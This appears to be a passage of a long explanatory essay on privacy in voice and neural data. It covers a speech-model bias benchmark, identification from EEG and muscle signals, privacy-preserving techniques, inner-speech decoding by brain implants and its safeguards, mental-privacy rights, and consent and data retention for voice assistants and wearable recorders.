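A refusal also doesn't stop a model from using what it hears. VoxSafeBench played models the same script in a man's voice and a woman's voice and asked which speaker suited a job better. For jobs that women mostly hold, Gemini 3 Pro's stereotyped choices outnumbered its counter-stereotyped ones by 52 percentage points. The question pushed models to choose, and when VoxSafeBench explicitly allowed a neutral answer, the average lean toward stereotyped choices across models shrank from 14.5 points to 8.9. A job applicant would have no way to know that her voice had affected the choice.

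### What brain and muscle signals reveal

EEG recordings from the scalp can also identify people. In 2016, researchers at Binghamton University showed 50 volunteers words and pictures, including foods and celebrities' faces, and identified every volunteer from their averaged brain responses. Three years earlier, a Berkeley team had used a consumer headset with a single electrode to check the identities of 15 people and reported 99% accuracy. The team chose the mental task and the acceptance threshold separately for each person, which makes the result look better.

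Both groups were far smaller than those in which software can identify a voice, and EEG changes from day to day with sleep, caffeine and the fit of the electrodes. Even so, *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review by Sun, Mao and colleagues at China's PLA Information Engineering University, reports that software can link recordings from different sessions to the same person. EEG also carries information about traits such as sex. In 2018, van Putten and colleagues distinguished men from women with just over 80% accuracy, using clinical recordings with a full set of electrodes.

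Home EEG is best at measuring sleep and fatigue, because the brain's rhythms slow visibly as a person falls asleep. A 2020 validation of the Dreem headband on 25 people found that its software agreed with sleep experts' consensus 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the individual experts. Claims to measure attention are weaker. Headset companies typically use their own formulas to turn the strength of a few frequency bands into a score, and blinks distort these recordings, like any EEG. In 2019 a Chinese primary school had pupils wear headbands that reported such scores to the teacher, and local officials suspended the practice after a public outcry.

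Emotion is harder to read from EEG than from the voice. In DEAP, a widely used dataset, 32 people watched music videos and rated how they felt. Software in the original study classified whether a person was excited with 62% accuracy and whether the feeling was pleasant with 57.6%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about the same. Later papers report over 90%, but often after cutting one recording into short pieces and putting some in the training set and others in the test set, which lets the software succeed by recognising the recording instead of the emotion.

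EEG can also reveal what someone recognises. About 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful among other items, the scalp voltage rises, a response called the P300. Martinovic and colleagues (2012) showed 28 people wearing a consumer headset images of banks, faces, maps and digits, and used the P300 to guess their bank, where they lived or the first digit of their PIN. The guesses reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15 to 40% compared with random guessing. For a digit, that is like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven. The participants had to watch the screen while the images repeated many times, so an app could not do this unnoticed in a second or two. People who know about the method can also spoil it by making small secret responses to the other items.

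Muscle signals also identify people, because arms differ in muscle size, skin and how people move them. In 2022 researchers released wrist and forearm recordings of 43 people over three days, partly for research on identifying people. A wristband could also pick up a tremor, a medical sign the wearer may not have noticed yet.

### Following the data

Sun and colleagues trace privacy risk through the whole life of a brain recording. Their test at each stage is whether the system holds more than its task needs, so a sleep tracker should have no way to reveal the wearer's identity or mood. For a woman who wears a headband at night, the stages look like this:

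| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The headband records her EEG | The signal holds more than her sleep stages |
| Transmission and storage | The company keeps it under her account | A thief or a buyer links it to other data |
| Training | Her nights help to improve the software | The model reveals that she was in the data |
| Inference | The app returns a nightly score | Repeated scores give away her state or habits |
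| Feedback and long use | The app adapts to her | Years of logs become a profile |

They also grade protections from 1 to 4. Access controls and removing names get 1, keeping data in separate places gets 2, adding statistical noise gets 3, and computing on encrypted data gets 4. A system that encrypts its input at level 4 may still deserve a low grade overall if anyone can query its output repeatedly. The grades describe the kind of guarantee and are a poor guide to how well a particular product resists attack. Most of the evidence behind them concerns EEG during training and inference, so the advice on implants and storage is largely extrapolated.

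### Protections and what they cost

**Processing on the device** keeps the recording from the company, but the device has to use a smaller model, which makes more mistakes. OpenAI reported that its smallest English Whisper recogniser, with 39 million parameters, got 5.6% of words wrong on clear read speech, while the largest, with 1,550 million, got 2.5% wrong. In March 2025, as it prepared to launch Alexa+, Amazon removed an option that had let some Echo owners keep their recordings on the device.

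**Voice conversion** replaces the speaker's voice with another and keeps the words. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a regular competition, tests how well this works. In 2024 one of the organisers' reference systems raised the equal error rate of speaker-identification software from about 5% to 34%, where 50% is pure guessing. It also raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from about 1.9% to 4.4%. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) argues that hiding the voice still leaves the person's attributes, and that sex, age, accent and profession together form a profile. The 2024 systems were also supposed to preserve emotion, which is useful for a call centre's statistics but doesn't help a caller who wants to hide being upset. Because conversion keeps the words, it also leaves in identifying statements such as "this is Margaret from number 12".

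**Removing unneeded information** targets particular traits. Sun and colleagues describe work by Meng and colleagues that added small disturbances to EEG to make it harder for software to recover identity, sex and experience with BCIs. Average accuracy on those traits fell from 62.25% to 35.70%, while performance on the main task barely fell. This protection reduces main-task accuracy the least, but it covers only the traits that engineers chose to label. An attacker who uses a different kind of model may also recover more.

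**Federated learning** leaves recordings on each person's device and sends the company only the changes they make to a shared model. Accuracy can suffer because people's data differ so much, but the larger problem is that the changes carry information about the speaker. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) tested whether an attack could infer traits from these changes in three speech recognisers. The attack distinguished speakers aged 18 to 24 from those aged 35 to 44 with 94 to 100% accuracy, and native from accented speakers with 80 to 100%. It did little better than chance at identifying the speaker's sex, the easiest trait to hear in a recording. The samples were small, but they show that personal traits can leak even when the audio stays on the device.

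**Differential privacy** puts a mathematical limit on such leaks by adding noise during training. For two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S, the training procedure M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that including one person's data hardly changes how likely training is to produce any particular model, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Apple researchers estimated how much accuracy a speech recogniser loses under this protection. It made 1.3 more errors per 100 words with ε = 7.2, and 4.6 more with ε = 4.5. Both estimates are for far more users than the researchers had data for. Even at ε = 4.5, one person's data can make some outcomes 90 times more likely, so the formal guarantee is loose, though actual attacks usually achieve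 much less than the limit allows. Sun and colleagues expect a greater loss of accuracy for EEG, where datasets are small, people vary widely and the signal is already noisy.

Computing on encrypted data hides the recording from the server completely, but it is slow and often requires engineers to simplify the model. This makes it hard to use in a BCI that has to respond immediately.

### A minute of speech and a minute of EEG

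Some advocates of special protection for neural data argue that they are unlike any other personal data. One way to test this is to compare what a stranger could learn from a minute of phone audio with what they could learn from a minute of brain activity recorded by a four-electrode headband.

| | Speech | Headband EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Words | About 150 | None |
| Identity | Reliable from a few seconds | Shown in small groups |
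| Sex | About 93% | Over 80%, but with clinical equipment |
| Mood | Weak, though the words often help | Weaker |
| Illness | Some signs of dementia, in group studies | Little, since clinical EEG usually takes 20 minutes or more and about 20 electrodes |
| Collection | Any nearby phone | The person must wear the device |

On present evidence, a minute of speech reveals far more than a brain recording does. Sun and colleagues argue that neural data are special because the signal itself is linked to the person, even after the name is removed. But this is also true of voice, because the length and shape of the speaker's vocal tract affect every recording.

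Other differences do support the claim. A person can keep quiet on the phone but cannot stop her brain producing a signal while she wears a headband. She also knows roughly what her voice gives away, because she has heard other people's voices all her life, but nobody can look at their own EEG and judge whether to share it. A headband worn every night also collects hundreds of hours of recordings, and future software may get more out of them. Some implants can also pick up words that a person never tried to say.

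These points support extra care with long recordings and implants, but they don't justify treating the minute of headband recording as more sensitive than the phone call.

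## Inner speech and mental privacy

Researchers and prospective users of speech BCIs worry that an implant could pick up words its user meant to keep in her head. This would reduce her *mental privacy*, a person's control over whether others learn their unexpressed thoughts and feelings.

Mental privacy is close to three older notions. Suppose a woman privately thinks her new manager is a fool. If a device decoded that thought and passed it to him, she would lose mental privacy. If she had written it in an email and the email company leaked it, she would lose *data privacy*, which concerns how others handle existing records. If her employer punished her for the opinion or tried to make her give it up, it would violate her *freedom of thought*. If the police questioned her about a crime against the manager, she could use her *right to silence*, which in many countries lets suspects refuse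 to answer. That right assumes that a person who says nothing reveals nothing, and a good enough decoder would make that assumption false.

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, further divides mental privacy into a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense covers inferences about a person's traits and risks, such as her risk of depression. The narrow sense covers the content of her current mental state, such as a sentence she is saying in her head.

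### Decoding inner speech on request

The best evidence on the narrow kind comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a study of four people with electrode arrays in the motor cortex. T12, T15 and T17 have ALS, and T16 had a brainstem stroke. T15 is the man from the Davis trial, and T17 can move only his eyes.

The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. A simple classifier predicted the word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The classifier identified 72.6% of the words that T12 imagined saying and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud. For T16, it was more accurate on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%).

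The same word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the person attempted it, imagined it, heard it or read it. Inner speech looked like a scaled-down version of attempted speech. In participant T12, the patterns for different words were only about 52% as far apart when she imagined them as when she attempted them. Kunz and colleagues suggest that this activity may be too weak to move the muscles. Because the patterns were similar, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance.

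Three participants then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time, copying them from a screen. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, T15 and T16 had error rates between 26% and 54%. News reports of 74% accuracy were quoting the best of these results. T16's rate was 52%, so the 26% and 54% rates both seem to be T15's, on different days. Each session tested 15 to 29 sentences. In the later tests, T15 imagined moving his mouth while a well-known actor's voice came out.

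These results are far worse than those of T15's system, which gets 99% of words right when he tries to speak aloud. The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. Some users will therefore want a device that decodes inner speech, even though it poses a greater privacy risk.

### What leaked without instruction

Participants produced all of that inner speech on request. To look for unprompted inner speech, Kunz's team set tasks in which people tend to talk to themselves.

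In one task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a few seconds before moving a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her to use words. While she waited, the researchers could decode the direction of each arrow from activity in her speech area with better than chance accuracy. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to redraw a line from memory, which people are more likely to do by picturing it. When they told her to memorise the arrows in words, the signal grew stronger. T16 showed a weaker effect, for the first arrow only.

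In another task, T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted those of one kind. The team decoded the recordings with a vocabulary limited to the numbers one to twenty and no built-in assumption about their order. The decoded numbers rose during the count by 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16, where perfect decoding of a steady count would give 1. With the normal 125,000-word language model, the same recordings produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, though each grid had 10 to 20 shapes to count. So a device set up for conversation would reveal little of the count, but somebody who already knew that the person was counting could limit the decoder to numbers and learn more.

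Free thought was much harder to decode. The researchers asked T15 and T16 to do things such as think of a favourite film quotation, go over their morning routine or clear their minds. Verbal prompts such as the quotation produced an average of 22.3 decoded words from T15 and 9.3 from T16. The text was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the team did not publish it, partly because nobody could tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts. The decoder produced about five words even when the participants were trying to clear their minds. Those may have been stray thoughts, or the language model may have made words out of noise.

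Free thought is hard to decode partly because researchers need to know which words a person was thinking, and when, to train or check a decoder. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) explains that spontaneous inner speech can't be matched to the recording in this way. Much thinking may also happen without words. Kunz and colleagues suspect that decoding may work only for explicitly verbal activities such as counting, memorising a list or recalling lyrics.

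The loudness of inner speech may also affect its privacy. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in an fMRI scanner to repeat syllables in their heads, softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech-motor areas when the inner voice was louder. If this holds for implants, they are most likely to pick up the loudest inner speech, which could include things people would not say aloud.

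### The signal for trying to speak

Since attempted and imagined words share a code, a decoder needs some other signal to tell them apart. Kunz's team found one by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within the same session, so that the slow drift in brain signals could not explain a difference. In all four participants, the average activity for attempted words was clearly separate from the average for imagined words. The researchers call the direction from one average to the other the *motor-intent dimension*:

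v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

Here each c is the average activity pattern over all seven words. To test what information v carries, they removed it from each recording x, leaving x − (x·v)v, and retrained the classifier. It still recognised words about as well as before, but it confused attempted speech with inner speech much more often. So v mostly carries information about whether the person is trying to speak, and little about which word. v was present even in T17, who cannot move his mouth at all.

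### Two safeguards

Kunz and colleagues tested a change in training for BCIs that decode attempted speech. They gave the network attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes, as usual, and added imagined sentences labelled as silence. The new decoder handled attempted speech about as well as before and produced no output during nearly all the imagined sentences.

They tested this only on stored recordings, and both the training and the test used inner speech produced on request from a 50-word vocabulary. Wandering thoughts might produce different signals, though if those signals are weaker, they should also be less likely to trigger the decoder. Some support comes from a live system, Silva's detector, which did not activate while a man recalled memories.

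This training can't help someone whose BCI runs on inner speech, because her messages and her private thoughts are the same kind of activity. For this case, the team tried a mental keyword, "chitty chitty bang bang", which they chose because people rarely think it by chance. The software suppressed all output until it detected the phrase. T12 imagined 40 sentences, once with the keyword in front and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* says the participants used the phrase, but only T12 tested it.

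The result is encouraging, but there are reasons to doubt that it would carry over to daily life:

- The test was small. Even if none of the 40 sentences without the keyword unlocked the device, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level.
- Half of the sentences began with the keyword, and the researchers had built that proportion into the language model. At home, private thoughts would far outnumber messages, so rare mistakes would add up as they do with a smart speaker.
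- Once unlocked, the system got 43% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 24% for T12 in the earlier test.
- The software has to decode everything in order to find the keyword. The lock keeps private words off the screen, but the computer still processes them, so the user also depends on whoever runs it not to store them.

### Decoding meaning with fMRI

Electrodes in the motor cortex pick up words as the brain prepares to pronounce them. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that works on meaning instead. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers trained a model to predict each person's brain activity from the words. To decode a new recording, the system uses a language model to propose word sequences, predicts the brain activity each would cause,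 and keeps the sequences whose predictions best match the recording.

The decoder's output is a paraphrase that, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), closely matched the original meaning about half the time. When a participant heard a speaker say "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." It got the topic right but changed "I" to "She", which would matter a great deal if someone treated the text as evidence of what a person thought. The method also worked when participants imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

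The decoder needed a person's cooperation during both training and decoding. Each person had to spend hours in the scanner to train it, because a decoder trained on one person produced nonsense with another. Physics World reported that participants could sabotage the decoding by doing a separate mental task. On this evidence, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought there was a very long way to go before anyone need worry about scanners detecting thoughts.

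Later work has weakened the first of these protections. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on two people and transferred them to a third. They used a converter that learns to map one person's brain activity onto another's from recordings of both people hearing the same stories or watching the same films. After 70 minutes of silent films, the transferred decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for one trained on ten hours of the person's own data. Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, describes the published version of the method, which needs the new person to watch about an hour of silent films. Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, used the method to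 recover the gist of films and stories from two people with aphasia, one of whom had severe difficulty using and understanding language.

The new person still has to lie in a scanner, and Airhart reports that thinking about something else still ruins the output. But people may no longer understand what they are cooperating with. Tang and Huth warn that when films can be used to adapt a language decoder to a new person, people can no longer tell from the kind of data they provide what others could decode from it. A volunteer who agreed to watch cartoons for a study of vision would have little reason to expect this. Resistance also works only during the scan, so better software might later decode a stored recording from a volunteer who did not resist.

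In all of these studies, the researchers chose the story or film, or told participants what to imagine. The same is true of Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025), which generated text descriptions of videos that people watched or deliberately recalled. Horikawa calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of mental content, and leaves mind-wandering and dreams to future work.

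### Can a headset overhear inner speech?

The risk to most people depends on whether cheaper or more portable sensors can do what fMRI does. Results from 2026 suggest that they can't yet.

| Recording | Task | People | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Typing sentences | 9 | 61% of words right | – |
| EEG | Imagining one of four directions | 10 | 39.5% right | 25% |
| EEG | Imagining one of eight words | 4 | 20.6% right | 12.5% |
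| EEG | Imagining one of eight words | 3 | 25.5% right | 12.5% |

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2, the source of the MEG result. Each person typed for ten hours while the scanner recorded their brain activity. Typing is a deliberate movement, so the result tells us little about inner speech. The scanner is also the size of a room, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). An earlier version, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

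The EEG results come from *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (Suva, Sajin and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten decoders, including a large pretrained one. All reached about the same low accuracy on each dataset. This suggests that the signal and the small amount of data limit accuracy, and that a better model would not help much.

Even the 39.5% accuracy may be an overestimate. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested two other neural networks on the same recordings of imagined directions. When the researchers held out a whole session for testing, both networks scored 25%, no better than guessing. Suva and colleagues instead divided each person's recordings into five parts and tested on each in turn, which may have made the test easier in the same way as in the EEG emotion studies. The models also differed,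 so the cause of the gap isn't certain.

Zhang, Siok and Wang (2026) also stress in *Imagined Speech Brain–Computer Interface*, their review of 103 studies, that a high score on a short list of words is weak evidence that a system can decode open conversation. For now, the narrow kind of mental privacy is at risk mainly for people with implants or in large scanners.

### Is the signal meant for anyone?

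In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) propose judging decoders by whether the signals they use carry *communicative intent*, meaning that the person intends them as a message. The brain turns an idea into speech in stages. The early stages represent concepts, which stay much the same whether a bilingual speaker is about to say "woman" in English or in Chinese. The last stage, in the motor cortex, represents the movements for one particular word.

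Sankaran and Chiong see less danger of surveillance in decoding motor signals, which usually mean that somebody is trying to speak, than in decoding signals for meaning, which are also active when a person watches a film or thinks privately. But they reject a rule that would allow motor decoders and ban decoders that work on meaning. People whose strokes have damaged the speech-motor cortex may need the second kind, and the Kunz study shows that motor signals don't always come from an attempt to communicate. Sankaran and Chiong want researchers to test whether a decoder trained on intended speech also responds to private thought, and journalists to ask whether that test was done.

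### The argument for a new right

Several scholars were calling for new legal rights before most of these results existed. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno (2017) proposed four, including mental privacy, in *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology*. In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues called in *Nature* for strict limits on the sale of neural data, comparing them to the ban on selling organs. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience, which includes mental privacy. Their proposals differ, but most of the case rests on three premises:

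1. People have a strong interest in deciding whether others learn their unexpressed thoughts.
2. Neurotechnology can reveal those thoughts, or soon will.
3. Existing rights don't protect them well enough.

Lavazza (2026) points out in *Promises but Also Perils* that people consider many ideas they end up rejecting. If others could see these ideas, they might mistake a passing impulse for a conviction, and people who knew they were being watched might start thinking more cautiously. Friends guess each other's thoughts from their faces all the time, but they rely on what a person shows, and she can usually keep a straight face or leave the room. A decoder could take that option away. The interest in keeping thoughts private therefore supports a right against bypassing people's control over what they reveal, but not a right against guessing.

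Sceptics of the technology's power can point out that decoding free thought produced gibberish and that EEG decoding did little better than guessing. Lavazza replies that a wrong inference can also be intrusive if someone treats it as reliable, and that rules are easier to shape before devices spread. He accepts that current speech BCIs can't secretly read anyone's thoughts. The evidence is strong enough to justify building safeguards into implants now, but the idea that devices could read the thoughts of people without implants is still a forecast.

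The most disputed step in the case for neurorights is the claim that existing rights leave a gap. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), argues that adding rights too freely devalues them, and that lawyers should instead develop the ones we have, above all freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno had argued that privacy rules mostly protect information that has already left the person, whereas brain data is hard to separate from its source. That is a fair criticism of data privacy rules, but it doesn't answer Bublitz's point about freedom of thought, which protects the source directly. Farahany takes a middle position and would mostly update how existing rights are interpreted.

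Whether courts apply freedom of thought or a new right to mental privacy affects how much protection people get. Human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so if decoding a suspect's thoughts violates it, no state interest can justify the decoding. Ienca treats mental privacy as a relative right, to be balanced against other interests, which could let a court allow decoding for a serious enough crime. The new right could therefore protect a suspect less than freedom of thought would, if courts were willing to apply freedom of thought to decoders. They have had little occasion to do so, and the statutes and treaties that now mention neural data vary widely.

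Bublitz also objects that these proposals treat the brain as special. A company that works out a woman's secret from her search history has learned the same thing as one that decodes it from her brain activity. Yuste's supporters can reply that she chose to type her searches but, like the headband wearer, cannot choose what her brain signals reveal. That is a reason for stricter rules on collecting brain data, but the harm of exposure is the same either way. A right defined by what others learn, and by whether she chose to reveal it, would cover both cases, however the information was obtained.

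### Three hard cases

A woman with an implant silently practises telling her sister "I'm furious about Sunday", then decides not to say it. If the device speaks the sentence anyway, it has breached her mental privacy, even though she chose every word and the device got them all right. The distinction between motor signals and meaning doesn't help here, because a rehearsal is a detailed plan for speaking. With an attempted-speech BCI, the motor-intent signal could show that she wasn't trying to say it. With an inner-speech BCI, a rehearsal and an intended message may look identical, and a keyword protects her only if she hasn't already used it to unlock the device. If she has, she would need to see the text and approve it before anyone else could hear it.

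Ienca uses the example of a diary to answer the claim that decoding is harmless because it only interprets. Reading someone's diary also takes interpretation, and it is still a violation. But strictly speaking, a diarist has expressed her thoughts by writing them down, so ordinary privacy covers the book. Someone who mutters to himself near a smart speaker is in a similar position. A diary differs from decoded inner speech because the diarist decided to make a record and can destroy it. The difference can't be how sensitive the content is, since a diary may be far more intimate than anything the Kunz team decoded. If she writes her diary through a BCI, the text is a diary like any other, but the brain recording behind it may also contain sentences she considered and left out.

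A man using an inner-speech BCI opens his bank's website, and his password comes to mind. Freedom of thought is hardly relevant, because nobody asked him for the password and it reveals nothing about his character or beliefs. Mental privacy does apply, because it concerns his control over what others learn, however dull the content. A random string of characters might be decoded incorrectly, since a language model favors ordinary words. A PIN is more exposed, given how well a decoder restricted to number words followed silent counting. If the digits appear only on his own screen and the system deletes them, he gets a fright, but nobody else learns the PIN. If they stay in a log that the company's engineers can open, he has lost control of the PIN even if none of them looks.

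## Consent to recording and decoding

The man whose PIN sits in his BCI company's log may have ticked a box that allowed the company to keep logs. Whether the tick counts depends on whether it was valid consent. Medical ethicists, who have worked on this longest, usually require five things:

- information: somebody has told the person what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are
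- understanding: she has taken it in
- voluntariness: nobody has forced or manipulated her, and refusing won't cost her something she can't do without
- capacity: she can weigh the decision and express a choice
- power to withdraw: she can change her mind later, and the recording or treatment then stops.

Consent to voice assistants is weakest on users' understanding of what they are agreeing to, and the devices often record people who were told nothing about it. Implant trials inform participants far more carefully, but a participant who depends on the device to speak may find it very hard to refuse or withdraw.

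### What companies keep

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes what an Echo owner has agreed to. Amazon keeps her recordings and transcripts unless she deletes them or sets them to expire after 3 or 18 months. If she chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed a request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after her last request in that chat. Amazon trains its models on customers' interactions, and people review what it calls an "extremely small sample" of those interactions.

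After a customer deletes her voice recordings, Amazon may still keep records of the products she searched for, copies no longer linked to her, and any system it trained on her data. It also keeps a copy of the transcript when she reports a problem. If she uses the thumbs-down button to complain about an accidental recording, deleting the recording won't remove that copy.

By default, Google doesn't save the audio, but human reviewers, some from outside companies, read the text of some queries after Google has detached them from the user's account. Detaching a query protects the speaker less when the words identify them. Apple files the data that accompanies Siri requests, such as the names of contacts and installed apps, under a random identifier instead of the customer's account, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Its reviewers hear recordings only from customers who have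 turned on the Improve Siri & Dictation setting.

These pages are clear, and an owner who read them would be fairly well informed, but few people do. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed the clause about the child. A spoken interface makes reading even less likely, because the owner may never look at a screen after setting it up.

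Terms also change after purchase. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets the device take further requests without the wake word. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass details from earlier conversations to the developers of add-on programs. Amazon gives the example of a music service that learns about a customer's chats on snorkelling gear so that it can build a holiday playlist. The customer probably didn't expect a music company to learn about those chats when they had them.

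Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could have their speech processed on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon. The option worked on only three models, in English and in the United States, and Amazon told SecurityWeek that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon then removed the option and moved the customers who had chosen it to "Don't save recordings", under which its servers still receive the audio. Owners who objected could switch off the microphone or stop using a speaker they had bought on other terms.

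The low figure is weak evidence that customers didn't care, since most owned devices without the option. Amazon explained that its new AI features need the computing power of its servers. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist quoted by WashU, accepts that an Echo can't run a large model but thinks Amazon could have designed the service to give users more control.

Customers who refuse to let Amazon save recordings also lose Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, describes this as a loss of personalisation features. Some loss is fair, because the device can't recognise a voice without storing a sample of it. But a company could keep the sample and delete the later requests, so tying Voice ID to saved recordings penalises refusal unnecessarily.

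### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Nobody consents to a recording they don't know is happening. In 2019 users sued Apple and Google over recordings that their assistants made by mistake, and both cases ended in settlements:

| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| Recordings covered | 17 September 2014 to 31 December 2024 | 18 May 2016 to 19 March 2026 |
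| Final approval | 22 September 2025 (amended order) | 13 October 2026 |
| Typical payment | About $8 per device, for up to five devices | $18 to $56 for buyers, $2 to $10 for others |

The Siri terms come from the court's order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), and the payment details from CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*. The Google terms come from the court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that 1.49 million people filed claims and the lawyers will receive about $22.7 million plus costs.

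Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that the Siri plaintiffs alleged Apple let contractors listen to the recordings and shared data with advertisers. Apple and Google deny wrongdoing, and neither court decided whether the recordings were lawful. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain the Improve Siri setting on a web page.

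The Google settlement gives more to people who bought devices than to people who were only recorded. A buyer gets four points for each device, up to three devices, while someone whose conversation the assistant recorded by mistake gets one point. This reflects the strength of their claims in court. In 2022 the judge let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract but refused to let people with accidental recordings sue as a group. A woman whose arguments were recorded by a speaker her husband bought would therefore receive far less than he would.

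Visitors recorded by a household's voice assistant may receive nothing from the Google or Siri settlement. The Google settlement covers people with an Assistant device linked to their account and those who live with them. The Siri settlement covers owners and buyers of Apple devices, so a babysitter who has never owned or bought one has no claim, even if the family's HomePod recorded her call to her doctor.

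### People who never agreed

A host can warn guests about a smart speaker that stays in one room, but a wearable recorder goes wherever its owner goes. Siri Recap, a feature of the newest Apple Watches, listens for as much of the day as the wearer chooses and writes summaries of what people nearby said. Cox (2026) describes trying a test version in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*. In a café, it summarised his chat with a barista, who had no idea that it was listening, and then the barista's conversations with other customers. One detail it included was the city where a person's girlfriend's family lived. At home it captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a telephone call in another room. According to Apple's documentation, which Cox quotes, the software prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in.

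Apple leaves the feature off until the wearer turns it on, and lets the wearer limit it to certain hours and places. Summaries don't attribute remarks to speakers and expire after seven days unless the wearer keeps them, according to *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026). Fast Company Middle East reports that the software also removes financial data and government identity numbers. The raw audio stays in an isolated part of the chip, and only an encrypted, condensed transcript goes to Apple's servers, according to Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026).

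Most of this protects the wearer. Encryption keeps the summary from Apple and from thieves, but it doesn't protect the barista from the customer, who now has a searchable note of what the barista said. The software doesn't label speakers, but Cox found that a name spoken aloud can appear in the summary.

The watch's other listening feature, Live Rewind, protects bystanders more. When the wearer presses a button twice, it transcribes the previous 15 seconds and sounds a chime, even if the watch is muted. According to Apple, the text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims unless the wearer saves it. But the chime only notifies people after they have spoken. The barista could object, but he can't easily walk away from a customer, so his silence wouldn't show that he agreed.

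Other products raise the same difficulty. Amazon sells Bee, a wristband that captures and summarises conversations, which TechRadar's *Thanks to Siri Recaps, your Apple Watch is always listening* compares with Apple's feature. Meta's glasses add a camera. According to BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted the glasses. Such rules work better for bystanders than individual consent, because a barista can't negotiate with every customer, but his employer can tell them all to switch off their recorders at the counter.

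A parent consents on a child's behalf, which works only if the company knows that a child is speaking. Google saves audio from its children's features only if a parent has agreed through a supervised account. On a watch that a parent has set up for a family member, the Improve Siri setting is off and nobody can turn it on, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*. Neither measure covers a seven-year-old who talks to a smart speaker at a friend's house. The friend's parents have no authority to consent for her, and her own parents may not know that the device is there.

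### Agreeing to an implant

Consent to a brain implant involves more safeguards than accepting a privacy policy unread. Trial staff explain the surgery in person, and an ethics committee approves the consent form in advance. It is harder to judge whether someone with so much to gain from the implant is choosing freely.

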